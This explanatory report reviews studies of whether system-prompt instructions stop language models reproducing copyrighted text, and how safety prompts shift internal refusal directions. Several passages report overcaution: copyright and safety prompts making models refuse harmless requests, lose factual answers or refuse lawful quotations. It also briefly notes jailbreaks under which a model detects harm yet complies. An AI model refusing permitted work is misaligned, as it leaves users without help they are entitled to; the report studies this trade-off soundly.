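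The existing tests are too small to detect a 0.2-point increase in refusals. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* describes a set of 1,000 everyday questions, but judging by its percentages, the researchers seem to have scored only about 250, and 0.2% of 250 is half a question. A developer with a large product could measure the increase by adding the reminder to a random share of real conversations and comparing refusal rates. The developer could also avoid most of the extra refusals by adding the reminder only when a separate check flags a request.

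## Do instructions not to copy reduce the reproduction of memorised text?

Instructions not to copy usually make only a small difference to how much memorised text a model reproduces. In a test on passages from 16 novels, such an instruction changed the rate of near-verbatim copying by half a percentage point or less in each of four models. In a later test, an instruction reduced copying of web text from 19.9% to 16.0%, but it also made the model much worse at reciting famous passages when asked. Such instructions worked better on a small chat model that had memorised news articles, though it still copied some of them at length.

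### How researchers test for copying

Researchers usually test for copying by giving the model the opening of a known passage and comparing its continuation with the original. A model that hasn't memorised the passage is very unlikely to write fifty words of it in a row by chance.

Testing whether these instructions work requires a model that has memorised some text, and small models often haven't. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared three copyright defences on Llama-3.1-8B. The model could not exactly reproduce any of the test passages from five classic novels, so they trained it on those novels 20 times over before testing the defences. However, a model may treat text memorised this way differently from text it memorised in ordinary training.

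### What the overlap measures count

Suppose a novel continues with this 20-word sentence: "The keeper climbed the narrow stairs at dusk and lit the great lamp before the first ships reached the harbour." One model writes a close copy: "The keeper climbed the narrow steps at dusk and lit the big lamp before the first ships entered the harbour." Another writes a paraphrase: "As evening fell, the man who kept the light went up and kindled it, so that the boats could find port."

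| Measure | Close copy | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Longest unbroken run of matching words | 5 | 1 |
| Total words in matching runs of more than three words | 15 | 0 |
| Share of three-word sequences that the texts have in common | 33% | 0% |
| ROUGE-L | 85% | 20% |

ROUGE-L is the most common of these measures. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the original. The close copy matches 17 of the 20 words in order. The paraphrase matches only four: "the" three times and "and" once.

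*Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open models, gives a ROUGE-L of about 18% for unrelated texts, so a score of 20% is no sign of copying. Researchers usually set a threshold well above that and count the replies that exceed it. The threshold affects the result, because a reply that scores 60% counts as copying at a threshold of 50% but not at one of 80%.

Other measures compare content instead of wording. To measure semantic similarity, researchers use a separate model to convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare the lists. For fiction, they can also count how many of a novel's events and characters appear in a story the tested model was supposed to invent.

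### Why overlap is not infringement

US copyright law prohibits copying a substantial amount of an author's original expression, but it doesn't protect facts or ideas, and the fair-use doctrine allows some copying without permission. Courts have to consider all of this case by case, so an overlap score can flag lawful copying or miss infringement.

The close copy above would be lawful if the novel's copyright had expired, as it has for all five novels in *CopyShield*. The paraphrase shares almost no wording with the original, but a whole novel rewritten that way could still infringe. A US appeals court explained in 1930 that if copyright protected only the literal text, a plagiarist could escape liability by making trivial changes. Alshehyari and colleagues therefore call their threshold for similar meaning an indicator, not a legal determination.

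### Six prompts against copying the news

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, tested whether a developer can stop a trained model from reproducing particular works. Their benchmark, CoTaEval, includes six system prompts. Of the three the researchers wrote themselves, one forbids copyrighted content, one forbids repeating anything in the model's context word for word, and one forbids both.

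The other three prompts came from deployed products. GitHub Copilot's prompt tells the model to decline requests for copyrighted content and offer a summary or a similar task instead. The prompt for DBRX, an open model from Databricks, tells the model that it was not trained on copyrighted books and instructs it to send users elsewhere for lyrics, poems and news articles. Bing Chat's prompt tells the model that it "must not reply with content that violates copyrights".

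Of the six prompts, Bing Chat's reduced copying most, so the main results use it. This makes prompts in general look somewhat more effective than they are, because a developer who writes one prompt may not write one that works as well.

To test whether a model reproduces memorised text, the researchers trained Llama2-7B-chat on CNN articles and gave it the openings of 1,000 of them. They chose articles that the original model predicted well, hoping to get long copies, so the test doesn't measure how often a model copies in ordinary use. The training also damaged the model, lowering its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 48.2 to 35.3.

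The win rate combines eight overlap measures. It is the chance that a method does better than another randomly chosen method on a random article and measure, so a win rate of 54% doesn't mean that the method prevented 54% of copying. The win rate also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. One method scored 45.7% in one comparison and 63.0% in another with the same settings and the same usefulness scores, apparently because the other methods were different.

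### Results for memorised articles

The table compares the system prompt with the other methods. The score for facts measures how well the model answers questions about the blocked articles, and MT-Bench measures the quality of general conversation out of 10.

| Method | Win rate | Facts from blocked articles | MT-Bench | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6% | 40.5 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
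| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
| Random noise | 28.9% | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.99 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 4.7 | 0.53 |
| Unlearning (four versions) | 30.3% to 66.2% | 16.9 to 28.3 | 1.5 to 3.3 | 1.00 |

MemFree blocks sequences of words that appear in the protected text. The random-noise method adds random noise when the model picks among its most likely next words. R-CAD looks up the protected passage and makes its wording less likely. Unlearning trains the model further so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the articles.

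Only three versions of unlearning beat the prompt on copying, and they damaged the model far more. R-CAD preserved the model's usefulness but nearly halved its speed. R-CAD's score for facts also depends on the method not intervening when the model answers questions. The score fell to 5.7 when the researchers had R-CAD find the relevant article for every question. The prompt is therefore one of the better options in this test, and it is by far the easiest to add.

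However, the prompt also lowered the model's score for facts from the blocked articles by 18% and its score for facts from other news articles by 19%, from 40.6 to 33.0. Copyright doesn't protect these facts, so the model could have stated them without infringing it. The model may have refused some questions just because they were about the news.

The prompt also tended to work completely or not at all. The model continued an article about the death of the baseball player Nick Adenhart with 123 consecutive words of the original when it didn't have the prompt, but refused and copied nothing when it did. On other articles the overlap remained very high even with the prompt, so the model still produced many long copies that the average doesn't show.

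### Text in the model's context

A model can also copy text it has never memorised. For example, a chatbot with web search may find a news article, add it to the conversation and repeat it to the user. Wei and colleagues simulated this, without any extra training, by giving models the full text of protected news articles and book chapters along with each text's opening.

| Model | Text | Win rate, no protection | Win rate, system prompt | Win rate, MemFree |
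|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat | News | 25.4% | 59.1% | 45.7% |
| Llama2-7B-chat | Books | 23.8% | 43.5% | 51.2% |
| Llama2-70B-chat | News | 15.9% | 28.4% | 62.8% |
| Llama2-70B-chat | Books | 18.2% | 26.3% | 60.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | News | 16.4% | 18.7% | 71.8% |

The prompt beat MemFree only for the small Llama model on news. It made little difference to Gemma, perhaps because Gemma was not trained with system prompts, so the researchers had to add the text to the user's message. Bing Chat's prompt, which worked best on Llama, did not help DBRX, which the researchers tested separately. It lowered the win rate slightly, from 28.2% to 27.0%, while DBRX's own prompt raised it to 38.3%.

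The prompt reduced usefulness less than it did in the test on memorised text. The small Llama model answered questions about the blocked articles about equally well with and without the prompt (54.3 and 53.9), and the larger model's score hardly changed. This may be because the models were given the articles, but the two tests also used different versions of the small model.

The prompt telling models not to copy stopped copying completely in some cases and had no effect in others. When the small Llama model continued an article about a couple accused of spying for Cuba, it reproduced 154 consecutive words from the original, and its reply was identical with and without the prompt.

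### How MemFree decoding works

A language model writes by repeatedly ranking possible next tokens and choosing one. MemFree adds a check to each choice. The developer first stores every sequence of a certain length from the protected texts in a Bloom filter, a compact index for quickly checking whether a sequence is listed. If the model's first choice would complete a listed sequence, MemFree rejects it and tries the next choice until it finds one that is allowed.

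If the developer blocks six-word sequences from the invented lighthouse sentence, the model's most likely next word after "The keeper climbed the narrow" is still "stairs". MemFree rejects that word because it would complete a six-word match, so the model writes "steps" instead. The result could be the close copy above, which never matches more than five words in a row but still has a ROUGE-L of 85%.

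Wei and colleagues saw the same weakness in practice. Their models often got past the filter by misspelling a word or omitting a space, and then kept copying. The forced changes could also introduce errors. The year in "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season" became 200, and in a general test the filter turned $12,000 into "$12,00". Blocking only longer sequences, of 24 instead of 6, avoided the loss of usefulness but prevented less copying.

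MemFree needs a copy of every text it protects and control over how the model chooses words. An instruction needs neither, so it can in principle cover every book, including those the developer doesn't know the model has memorised.

### A reminder not to copy fiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) adapted Self-Reminder to copyright in *COPYBENCH*. Their version tells the model to be a responsible agent that "should not copy content from copyright-protected works in any form" or violate copyright law. They put it only before the request, not on both sides of it.

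The test of literal copying used 758 passages from 16 novels that models were likely to have memorised. Each model received the first 200 words of a passage and a request to continue it. The request was worded three ways, giving 2,274 prompts in total. A reply counted as a copy if its ROUGE-L with the next 50 words of the passage was above 80%.

To test for non-literal copying, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a story and asked it to write an original one. The 590 beginnings came from events in 118 novels, and each appeared in three differently worded prompts, for 1,770 in total. For each novel, GPT-4 extracted about 20 events and the main characters' names from a study guide. The researchers then counted the stories that repeated more than five events or more than three characters, excluding characters named in the prompt.

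A language model identified which events each story contained, but people who checked a sample agreed with only 68% of the events it found. Counting characters is more reliable because it only requires matching names.

The table gives the percentage of replies that counted as copies without protection, with the reminder and with MemFree.

| Model | Literal copying | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
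| Llama2-13B | 0.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 2.0 / 2.0 / 2.0 |
| Llama2-70B | 2.4 / 2.6 / 0.3 | 4.0 / 4.7 / 3.8 | 10.3 / 11.5 / 10.9 |
| Llama2-70B-Tulu | 1.0 / 0.7 / 0.1 | 2.8 / 2.0 / 2.9 | 4.6 / 3.3 / 4.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 10.5 / 11.0 / 0.6 | 6.9 / 5.9 / 7.2 | 15.6 / 15.0 / 15.5 |

The reminder had no consistent effect. Literal copying fell slightly in two models and rose slightly in the other two. The larger increase, in Llama3-70B, was about 11 replies out of 2,274, which could easily be chance.

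For Llama2-13B, the paper reports a 50% fall in literal copying. The starting rate was 0.1% of 2,274 prompts, and the only whole numbers that fit the published percentages are a fall from two copies to one. The same model's 33% increase in copied events was a rise from six stories to eight. The relative changes alone could make the reminder's effects look large, although it changed only three replies.

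MemFree removed at least 87% of literal copying in every model. Chen and colleagues write that it brought the rate to zero, but in their results 0.6% of replies from Llama3-70B were still copies, or about 14 copies, down from 239. They also gave MemFree the exact passages to block, but developers rarely know in advance which passages users will ask for.

This success seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' results for memorised news, where MemFree did little better than no protection. Different scoring methods explain at least some of the difference. If MemFree reduces a reply's ROUGE-L from 95% to 75%, Chen and colleagues no longer count it as a copy, but most of Wei and colleagues' measures still show a lot of overlap.

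Neither MemFree nor the reminder consistently reduced non-literal copying. This is unsurprising for MemFree, since a story can repeat a novel's plot without repeating any of its sentences. The reminder's phrase "in any form" could cover plots and characters, but three of the four models showed no clear improvement with it.

The reminder barely changed the models' usefulness or fluency, probably because it had little effect on their output overall. Llama2-13B's score for recalling facts from the novels fell from 20.9 to 19.8, and the other three models' scores changed by 0.2 or less.

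### Was it a fair test of the reminder?

Three of the four models are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or act as assistants. They treat a sentence about copyright as more text to continue. The researchers helped by including four worked examples of each task, but it is still unsurprising that a reminder had little effect on these models.

Llama2-70B-Tulu is the exception, because its developers trained it to follow instructions. With the reminder, its literal copying fell by 26%, its event copying by 28% and its character copying by 29%. Chen and colleagues do not regard these changes as significant, and literal copying fell by only six replies, from 23 to 17. But the number of stories with copied characters fell from about 82 to 58, which would be unlikely to happen by chance if the stories were independent. They aren't independent, because each novel supplied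 several beginnings. The results are therefore weak evidence that a reminder reduces copying by a model trained to follow instructions, and they can't rule out a reduction of a quarter or more.

Chat training reduced literal copying far more than the reminder did. Llama3-70B copied 10.5% of the passages, but Meta's chat-trained version copied only 0.2%. For Llama2-70B, the rate fell from 2.4% to 0.1%. With rates this low, a reminder added to either chat model could prevent only a few literal copies in this test. It could make the most difference to character copying, where the chat version of Llama3 still had a rate of 4.2%.

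Both benchmarks tested models that are now old, Llama 2 from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024. Their results show that a sentence about copyright can fail completely, but they don't measure how often it fails in an assistant released in 2026.

### Training a model to obey the instruction

*ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that teaches a model what an instruction not to copy means. The researchers found 16,000 short passages that the model had memorised, used another model to paraphrase each one, and then trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase to the original.

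Training a model this way also makes it bad at quoting when a user wants a quotation. The researchers therefore made a version with two system prompts, "Copying: No" and "Copying: Yes". They rewarded the model for preferring the paraphrase under the first prompt and the original under the second. They also mixed in ordinary training examples to preserve its other abilities.

The researchers tested these versions on Tulu3-8B, an open assistant built on Llama 3.1. The model received 64 tokens of web text and had to write the next 32, or 200 tokens of a book and had to write the next 50. A reply counted as a copy if its ROUGE-L overlap with the original was above 50%. For creative writing, they measured how much of the text consisted of 11-word sequences found in a large public collection of training data. They also asked for poems and the openings of public-domain books, and counted how often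 the model recited them correctly.

| Version | Web text copied | Books copied | Overlap in creative writing | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| With an ordinary prompt not to copy | 16.0% | 1.0% | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| With ParaPO and no prompt | 15.7% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| With mixed training and "Copying: No" | 7.6% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| With mixed training and "Copying: Yes" | 16.1% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

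The ordinary prompt is the closest of these to what most developers would use. It reduced web copying, which it was supposed to prevent, by 3.9 points, or a fifth, but it also reduced recall of quotations that users had asked for by 10.7 points, or more than a third. As with many safety prompts, it seems to have made the model more cautious in general without making it much better at recognising what to avoid.

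The book results include too few copies to show anything about the prompt's effect. All the book scores are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 passages were tested. If so, the fall from 1.2% to 1.0% was a fall from six copied passages to five.

Training made the instruction much more effective. With "Copying: No", web copying fell by 12.3 points, about three times as much as with the ordinary prompt. The improvement must come from how the model learned to respond to these words, because the wording alone would have little effect. Changing "No" to "Yes" restored almost all of the original quotation recall, which shows that the model still had the text memorised.

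However, telling the trained model not to copy also made it worse at other tasks. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares the quality of models' answers to instructions, fell from 32.8 to 23.9. When the model was trained without the ordinary examples, "Copying: No" reduced web copying to 0.1% but also reduced the AlpacaEval 2 score to 5.2. A developer could limit this loss by using "Copying: No" only for tasks such as creative writing, but the application would need a reliable way to decide when to use it.

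The paper gives Tulu3-8B the same AlpacaEval 2 score, to the last decimal place, with and without the ordinary prompt, and its other general scores are also identical. The researchers probably reused the original scores, so the matching scores aren't evidence that the ordinary prompt didn't reduce general ability.

### Where the numbers stand in 2026

*ParaPO* gives more recent figures for a plain instruction than either benchmark, and they are more relevant to developers because they come from an assistant. The fall of a fifth on web text is larger than CopyBench's results for base models would suggest. But Tulu3-8B is small, and Chen and colleagues point out that larger models memorise more. They tested no model with more than eight billion parameters.

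Studies of other defences often include a system prompt for comparison, but it isn't always a suitable one. The prompt in *SCOPE* (2025), which proposes adjusting a model's internal representations, instructs the model not to repeat "the information put in your context". This is almost identical to one of Wei and colleagues' prompts. It suits articles retrieved by a search tool, but a model could obey it fully and still recite a novel from memory. A poor result for such a prompt would therefore be weak evidence about an instruction that mentioned memorised books.

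Some newer defences restrict which words the model can choose, as MemFree does, but don't need a list of protected texts. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) pairs a capable model that may have memorised protected books with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. It draws each word from a mixture of the two models' predictions and caps how far, in total over the whole reply, the mixture can move from the small model's predictions. Since the small model has not seen the protected books, staying close to its predictions makes long copies unlikely.

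They tested the method on the same 16 novels as CopyBench and measured how much of the gap in copying between the two models it closed. It closed up to 75% of the gap, with nearly the original fluency and factual accuracy. For example, if the capable model had a copying score of 10 and the small one a score of 2, closing 75% of the gap would give the mixture a score of 4. The mathematical guarantee covers only the mixture's closeness to the small model, so a reply could still be unlawful.

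Stronger defences can interfere much more with legitimate use. Alshehyari and colleagues measured copying on a scale from 0 to 1 in the Llama model they had trained on five novels, though they did not test an instruction. Further training reduced the score from 0.263 to 0.002, but 58% of the model's answers to factual questions about the books then got stuck in repetitive loops. A detector that refused suspicious requests before the model could answer reduced the score to 0.029. It also blocked 84% of questions asking the model to describe events in the books.

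A developer who trains a model from scratch can instead try to prevent memorisation. *Apertus* tested this by adding passages from old books to the training data, repeating some up to 128 times, and using a training method meant to stop the model from memorising them. When the model was given the opening of a passage, its continuation overlapped with the original no more than unrelated texts did, however often the passage had been repeated. An instruction not to copy would therefore have had no copying of these passages to prevent.

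## Do such instructions help with ordinary requests, and what do products rely on?

Telling a model to be original reduces how much of its ordinary writing matches existing web text, but long copied passages still appear occasionally. In the main experiment, the share of matching text fell from about 16% to 6% in Meta's Llama 3.1 models and by at least 3 percentage points in GPT and Claude models. To qualify for Microsoft's legal protection, customers must instruct the model not to infringe, and for open-ended writing they must also use an output filter.

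### How often ordinary writing contains copied text

Most users ask a model for new text, such as a letter, a tutorial or a review, and never ask it to continue the opening of a novel. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how much existing text such users receive. They gave 3,696 requests to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The requests covered 15 tasks, including short stories, satire, encyclopedia articles, persuasive essays and film reviews.

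The companies don't disclose their training data, so the researchers searched 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They counted a passage in a reply as a match if it had at least 50 consecutive characters, or about nine words, that appeared in that text. They didn't count wording the model could have taken from the request. The overlap rate is the share of a reply's characters in these matches.

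Average overlap rates ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Explanatory writing had three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles had the most, at over 27%. Rates were similar in 72,839 real conversations with older models.

A match of 50 characters is often a stock phrase, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Longer matches are better evidence of copying, and they were much rarer. About 2.5% of replies contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. At that rate, a million such replies would include about 100 with a match of at least 1,000 characters.

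In one reply, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server. For six of nine models, the longest match contained code, although none of the requests explicitly set a coding task.

To check whether memorisation contributed to the overlap, the researchers asked each model for news articles about events before and after its training data ended. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Memorisation is a likely reason, but the web collection could contain reports only of the earlier events, so names and routine phrases connected with those events were more likely to match even if the model hadn't memorised a particular article.

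### How human writers compare

The human texts were 1,000 stories and 1,000 explanations from Reddit and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb. All were posted too late for the models to have trained on them. In all three groups, the median human text had no match of 50 characters, while the models' median overlap reached 7.5%. The models' average overlap was also higher than the human texts' for stories and explanations.

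Film reviews were the exception, with an average human overlap of more than 7%. Aerni and colleagues attribute this to plagiarism. They checked the 135 human reviews with at least 80% overlap and found that 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied other websites. But those 135 are only 3% of the reviews, so they could add at most about 3 points to a simple average, and the rest must come from less complete copying and stock phrases.

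### Two system prompts and their effects

The researchers then tried two system prompts on 11 of the tasks, covering 220 requests. One was an ordinary assistant prompt, adapted from the one Anthropic used for Claude in July 2024. It covers matters such as controversial topics and reply length, and doesn't ask for originality. The other was an originality instruction, which asks for text that is "completely original and free from any existing text on the Internet" and adds that searching online for a few words of the reply should turn up no match.

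| Outcome | Ordinary assistant prompt | Originality instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap, Llama 3.1 models | Slightly lower | About 16% → about 6% |
| Average overlap, GPT and Claude models | Slightly lower | At least 3 points lower |
| Matches longer than about 100 characters | Little change | Less common |
| Matches of 600–700 characters | Still occurred | Still occurred |

The ordinary prompt is a useful control, although it is much longer than the originality instruction. It also reduced overlap a little, so some of the originality instruction's effect may come from simply having a system prompt. The originality instruction usually reduced overlap more, so its content probably mattered too.

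The large fall in Llama's average overlap may have little to do with copyright. The researchers wrote the instruction to fit their measure, and a model can lower its score by rewording stock phrases that nobody owns. They also discarded common forms of refusal before measuring overlap, so the fall reflects changes in what the models wrote. A developer would also need to know whether the models refused more requests or wrote worse replies.

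The average overlap rate also hides rare long copies. Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies of 2,000 characters each, and one contains a copied passage of 700 characters. That passage adds only 0.035 percentage points to the average. An instruction could cut the average from 16% to 6% without removing that passage.

The experiment is too small to measure the effect on the longest copies precisely. If the researchers generated five replies per request, as they usually did for these tasks, each prompt produced about 12,000 replies across the 11 models. At the overall rate of 0.01%, only about one would contain a match of 1,000 characters. The instruction reduced the maximum length, but one or two unusual replies could determine that result. The matches of 600 to 700 characters that remained are stronger evidence, because even one shows that the instruction can fail. Aerni and colleagues conclude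 that prompting helps on average but can't replace defences against the worst cases.

### Microsoft's template and its legal commitment

Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* includes sample text for developers on protected material. Under this template, if a user requests copyrighted content such as books, lyrics, recipes or news articles, the model should politely refuse, explain that it can't provide the content, and give a short description or summary instead. The template ends with a general rule that the model must not violate copyright under any circumstances.

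A user who asks for a tutorial hasn't requested a copyrighted work, so the instruction to refuse doesn't apply. Only the general rule could prevent the model from copying someone's code into the tutorial, and the model can follow that rule only if it notices that it is copying. Aerni and colleagues at least instruct the model to avoid existing wording in every reply.

Microsoft doesn't report how well the template works. The nearest evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who tested a similar prompt from Bing Chat and found that it reduced copying in a small Llama model but not in DBRX. Microsoft and Google both recommend combining such messages with content filters.

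Many developers have a reason to include the instruction even if it has little effect. Microsoft has promised to defend Azure OpenAI Service customers against copyright claims over the service's output, and to pay any adverse judgments, if they have put the required safeguards in place. The first safeguard listed in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* is a "metaprompt", or system prompt, that directs the model to prevent copyright infringement. Customers can use Microsoft's sample or write their own.

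| Use | Instruction against infringement | Filter for known text or code | Customer's test report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended text, such as journalism or writing assistance | Required | Must block matches | Required |
| Open-ended code | Required | Must block matches, or label them so that the customer can follow the cited licence | Required |
| Other Azure OpenAI uses, including images | Required | Not required | Required |
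| GitHub products | Not required | Must block matches, unless the customer follows the cited licences | Not required |

Open-ended text and code applications also need a filter that blocks jailbreak prompts. For the required test report, customers must test whether their product outputs other people's content and address any significant, continuing reproduction they find. They must keep the results and give them to Microsoft if someone makes a claim. These rules apply to services whose system prompt or other safeguards the customer can configure, not to Microsoft's own Copilots with fixed safeguards.

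Customers must meet these requirements to keep the legal protection, but the requirements are not evidence that the instruction works. Microsoft could require the instruction because it is easy to add and might help. The test report may be more informative, since each customer has to look for copied text in the actual product. But customers only have to test the finished product, so a report could show that little copying remains without showing how much the instruction contributed.

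### The copyright rules in Claude's prompts

Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for its Claude chatbot, and one contains a much more detailed rule. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, tells the model not to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles, "in whole or in part". After refusing once, the model should also refuse narrower or reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation. It can offer to describe or analyse the work instead.

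Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, but the model must rely on its own knowledge of the date and refuse if it is unsure. The exemption doesn't mention prose, so taken literally, the rule would stop the model from quoting a sentence of a nineteenth-century novel, or a line of a recent book for a review. A model may well interpret the rule more sensibly. But an ordinary prompt not to copy made Tulu3-8B much worse at quoting on request, so this possible side effect is worth testing.

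Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks changes to these prompts, found that the prompt for the previous version, Fable 5, did not contain the rule. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), he suspects that Anthropic added it in response to a lawsuit by two music publishers, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell. The timing fits his guess.

The same prompt forbids drawing known characters, including with code, and gives an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The model in the example declines to draw Sonic but offers a skateboarding axolotl. Willison sent the model the same request and received nearly the same reply, including the axolotl. His test shows that the model can follow an example in its prompt, but it provides little evidence about how the model would treat a character or song that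 the prompt doesn't mention.

The refusal section of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, has no rule about lyrics or passages. Both prompts mention an "ip_reminder", one of several reminders that Anthropic may send when a classifier (an automatic check) flags something or another condition is met. The name suggests intellectual property, but neither prompt gives the reminder's wording. If the reminder depends on a classifier, it would not be sent when the classifier misses a problem.

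Anthropic's prompt pages don't report how much any of this text reduces copying. Comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 wouldn't isolate the prompt's effect, because the model changed too. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that updates to these prompts don't apply to its API, which gives developers direct access to the models. An outside researcher could therefore use the API to test Fable 5.1 with and without the rule, on requests for both lawful quotations and protected lyrics.

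### Instructions about characters in image generators

Evidence from image generators suggests that a specific warning can help when a general one doesn't. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked an open image model, Playground v2.5, for 50 well-known characters by name. A separate model recognised about 30 of them in the images. When GPT-4 first rewrote the requests to be more generic, following instructions taken from OpenAI's DALL·E system, the number fell to about 14. They also tried negative prompts, which list things for the image generator to avoid. The negative prompt "Copyrighted character" made no difference on its own, but combining the rewriting with a negative prompt that contained the character's name and ten associated keywords reduced the number to about four. The images still fitted the general request, such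 as for a cartoon mouse. But the method requires identifying which character the user has in mind. The results also may not apply to chatbot instructions, because a negative prompt acts directly on the image generator's calculations.

### How an output filter differs from an instruction

An output filter for known text compares a model's reply with a stored collection of text or code. If it finds a long enough match, the application can block the reply, cut it short or label the matching part. MemFree makes a similar comparison as the model chooses each word. Unlike an instruction, a filter doesn't depend on the model recognising a protected work or obeying a rule, but it can only find text in its collection.

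The two safeguards should therefore fail in different cases. The table gives the likely result for a filter that looks for long runs of matching words.

| Case | Instruction not to copy | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for the lyrics of a famous recent song | The model will probably recognise the request and may refuse | Blocks the lyrics if they are in the collection |
| A tutorial happens to contain 700 characters of existing code | The model may not notice | Blocks or labels the code if it is in the collection |
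| A user asks for a page of an obscure book | The model may refuse | Misses it if the book is not in the collection |
| A story repeats a novel's plot in new words | The model may avoid it, though CopyBench found no consistent benefit | Misses it |
| A reviewer asks for one sentence from a novel | The model may refuse needlessly | Allows it if the sentence is shorter than the minimum match |

Code is often free to reuse if the developer follows its licence, so a filter that labels a copy with its licence can also make the copy usable. Instructing the model to name the source would be less dependable, since Aerni and colleagues found that models sometimes attributed quotations to the wrong source or gave no source.

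Microsoft offers an asynchronous filter that can flag text retroactively. The company's legal commitment doesn't cover text flagged this way, and it covers flagged code only if the customer complies with the cited licence.

Aerni and colleagues saw signs of filters in the products they tested. Google's service sometimes returned a "RECITATION" error instead of a reply, and OpenAI's models occasionally stopped mid-sentence. The researchers did not count replies lost to errors, so Gemini's overlap rate may be low partly because a filter had already removed some copied text. The safeguards still missed some matches in the other replies, including long ones.

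Using an instruction and a filter together helps most when each catches what the other misses. Suppose 100 replies would contain copied text with neither safeguard, and that the instruction alone would prevent 40 of them and the filter alone would stop 80. If their failures are unrelated, 12 copies get through (60% of the 20 that the filter misses). That number falls to zero if the instruction prevents all 20, and rises to 20 if it prevents none of them. A developer can see which case is closest by testing the same requests with each safeguard alone and with both.

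### Safeguards in copyright disputes

Companies and their opponents also make claims about copying in lawsuits, where both sides have an interest in the answer. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic, sued by music publishers, agreed to stop Claude from giving out copyrighted song lyrics. The publishers alleged that Anthropic had scraped lyrics from websites and deliberately removed watermarks that identified their source. Anthropic could keep its promise with an instruction, a filter, further training or all three, so the agreement doesn't show that any one of them works. The later suit that Willison describes concerns training on databases of lyrics, which a rule against reciting lyrics doesn't change, even though it limits what users receive.

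Aerni and colleagues report that OpenAI has answered complaints about copying by arguing that deliberate extraction breaks its usage policies and that "regurgitation" is otherwise rare. They found that ordinary users can receive copied text too. OpenAI's claim that this is rare is reasonable for matches of 1,000 characters but much weaker for matches of 100, although many of the shorter matches would matter little in court.

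## What changes inside a model when a reminder is added?

A safety prompt shifts a model's internal activity in a direction that makes refusal more likely, for harmless requests as well as harmful ones. This fits the finding that most safety prompts make models refuse more without making them much better at telling the two apart. Experiments from 2026 suggest that models often detect that a request is harmful but fulfil it anyway, and that reminders make this less common.

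Some of this evidence is correlational, showing which internal patterns accompany refusals but not whether the patterns cause the refusals. Other studies change a pattern and check whether the model's replies change too. Both approaches require access to a model's internal calculations, so the evidence comes from open models.

### Directions associated with refusal

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called internal activations, often thousands of them, and each layer of the model revises the list. Just as two numbers can give a point on a map, the full list gives a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change, such as raising the first number by 2 and lowering the second by 1.

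Researchers can find a direction associated with refusal by averaging a model's activations over many harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues did this for several chat models. Removing the direction from the activations made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, so the direction affects refusal.

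Refusal probably involves more than a single direction, however. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, vague requests and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these kinds differed, but pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between increasing refusals and avoiding needless ones.

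*Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that distinguished a model's internal direction for harmfulness from its direction for refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but no longer refused it. A reminder could therefore make harm easier to detect, or make the model more likely to refuse once it has detected harm.

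### How safety prompts move requests

Chujie Zheng and colleagues tested whether safety prompts help models separate harmful queries from harmless ones (*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, 2024). They compared top-layer activations at the last token before the reply for both kinds of query, with and without a safety prompt.

Even without a safety prompt, the model's activations for harmful and harmless queries were already largely separate. In a workshop version of the paper, Chujie Zheng and colleagues (2024) report that safety prompts moved both kinds of query in similar directions, towards activations that made the model more prone to refuse, and did not noticeably increase the separation.

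Each invented score below is a request's position along the refusal direction, and the model refuses any request that scores above 6.

| Request | No prompt | Ordinary safety prompt | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake recipe | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| How to kill a frozen computer process | 4.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| A disguised harmful request | 5 | 7 | 8 |
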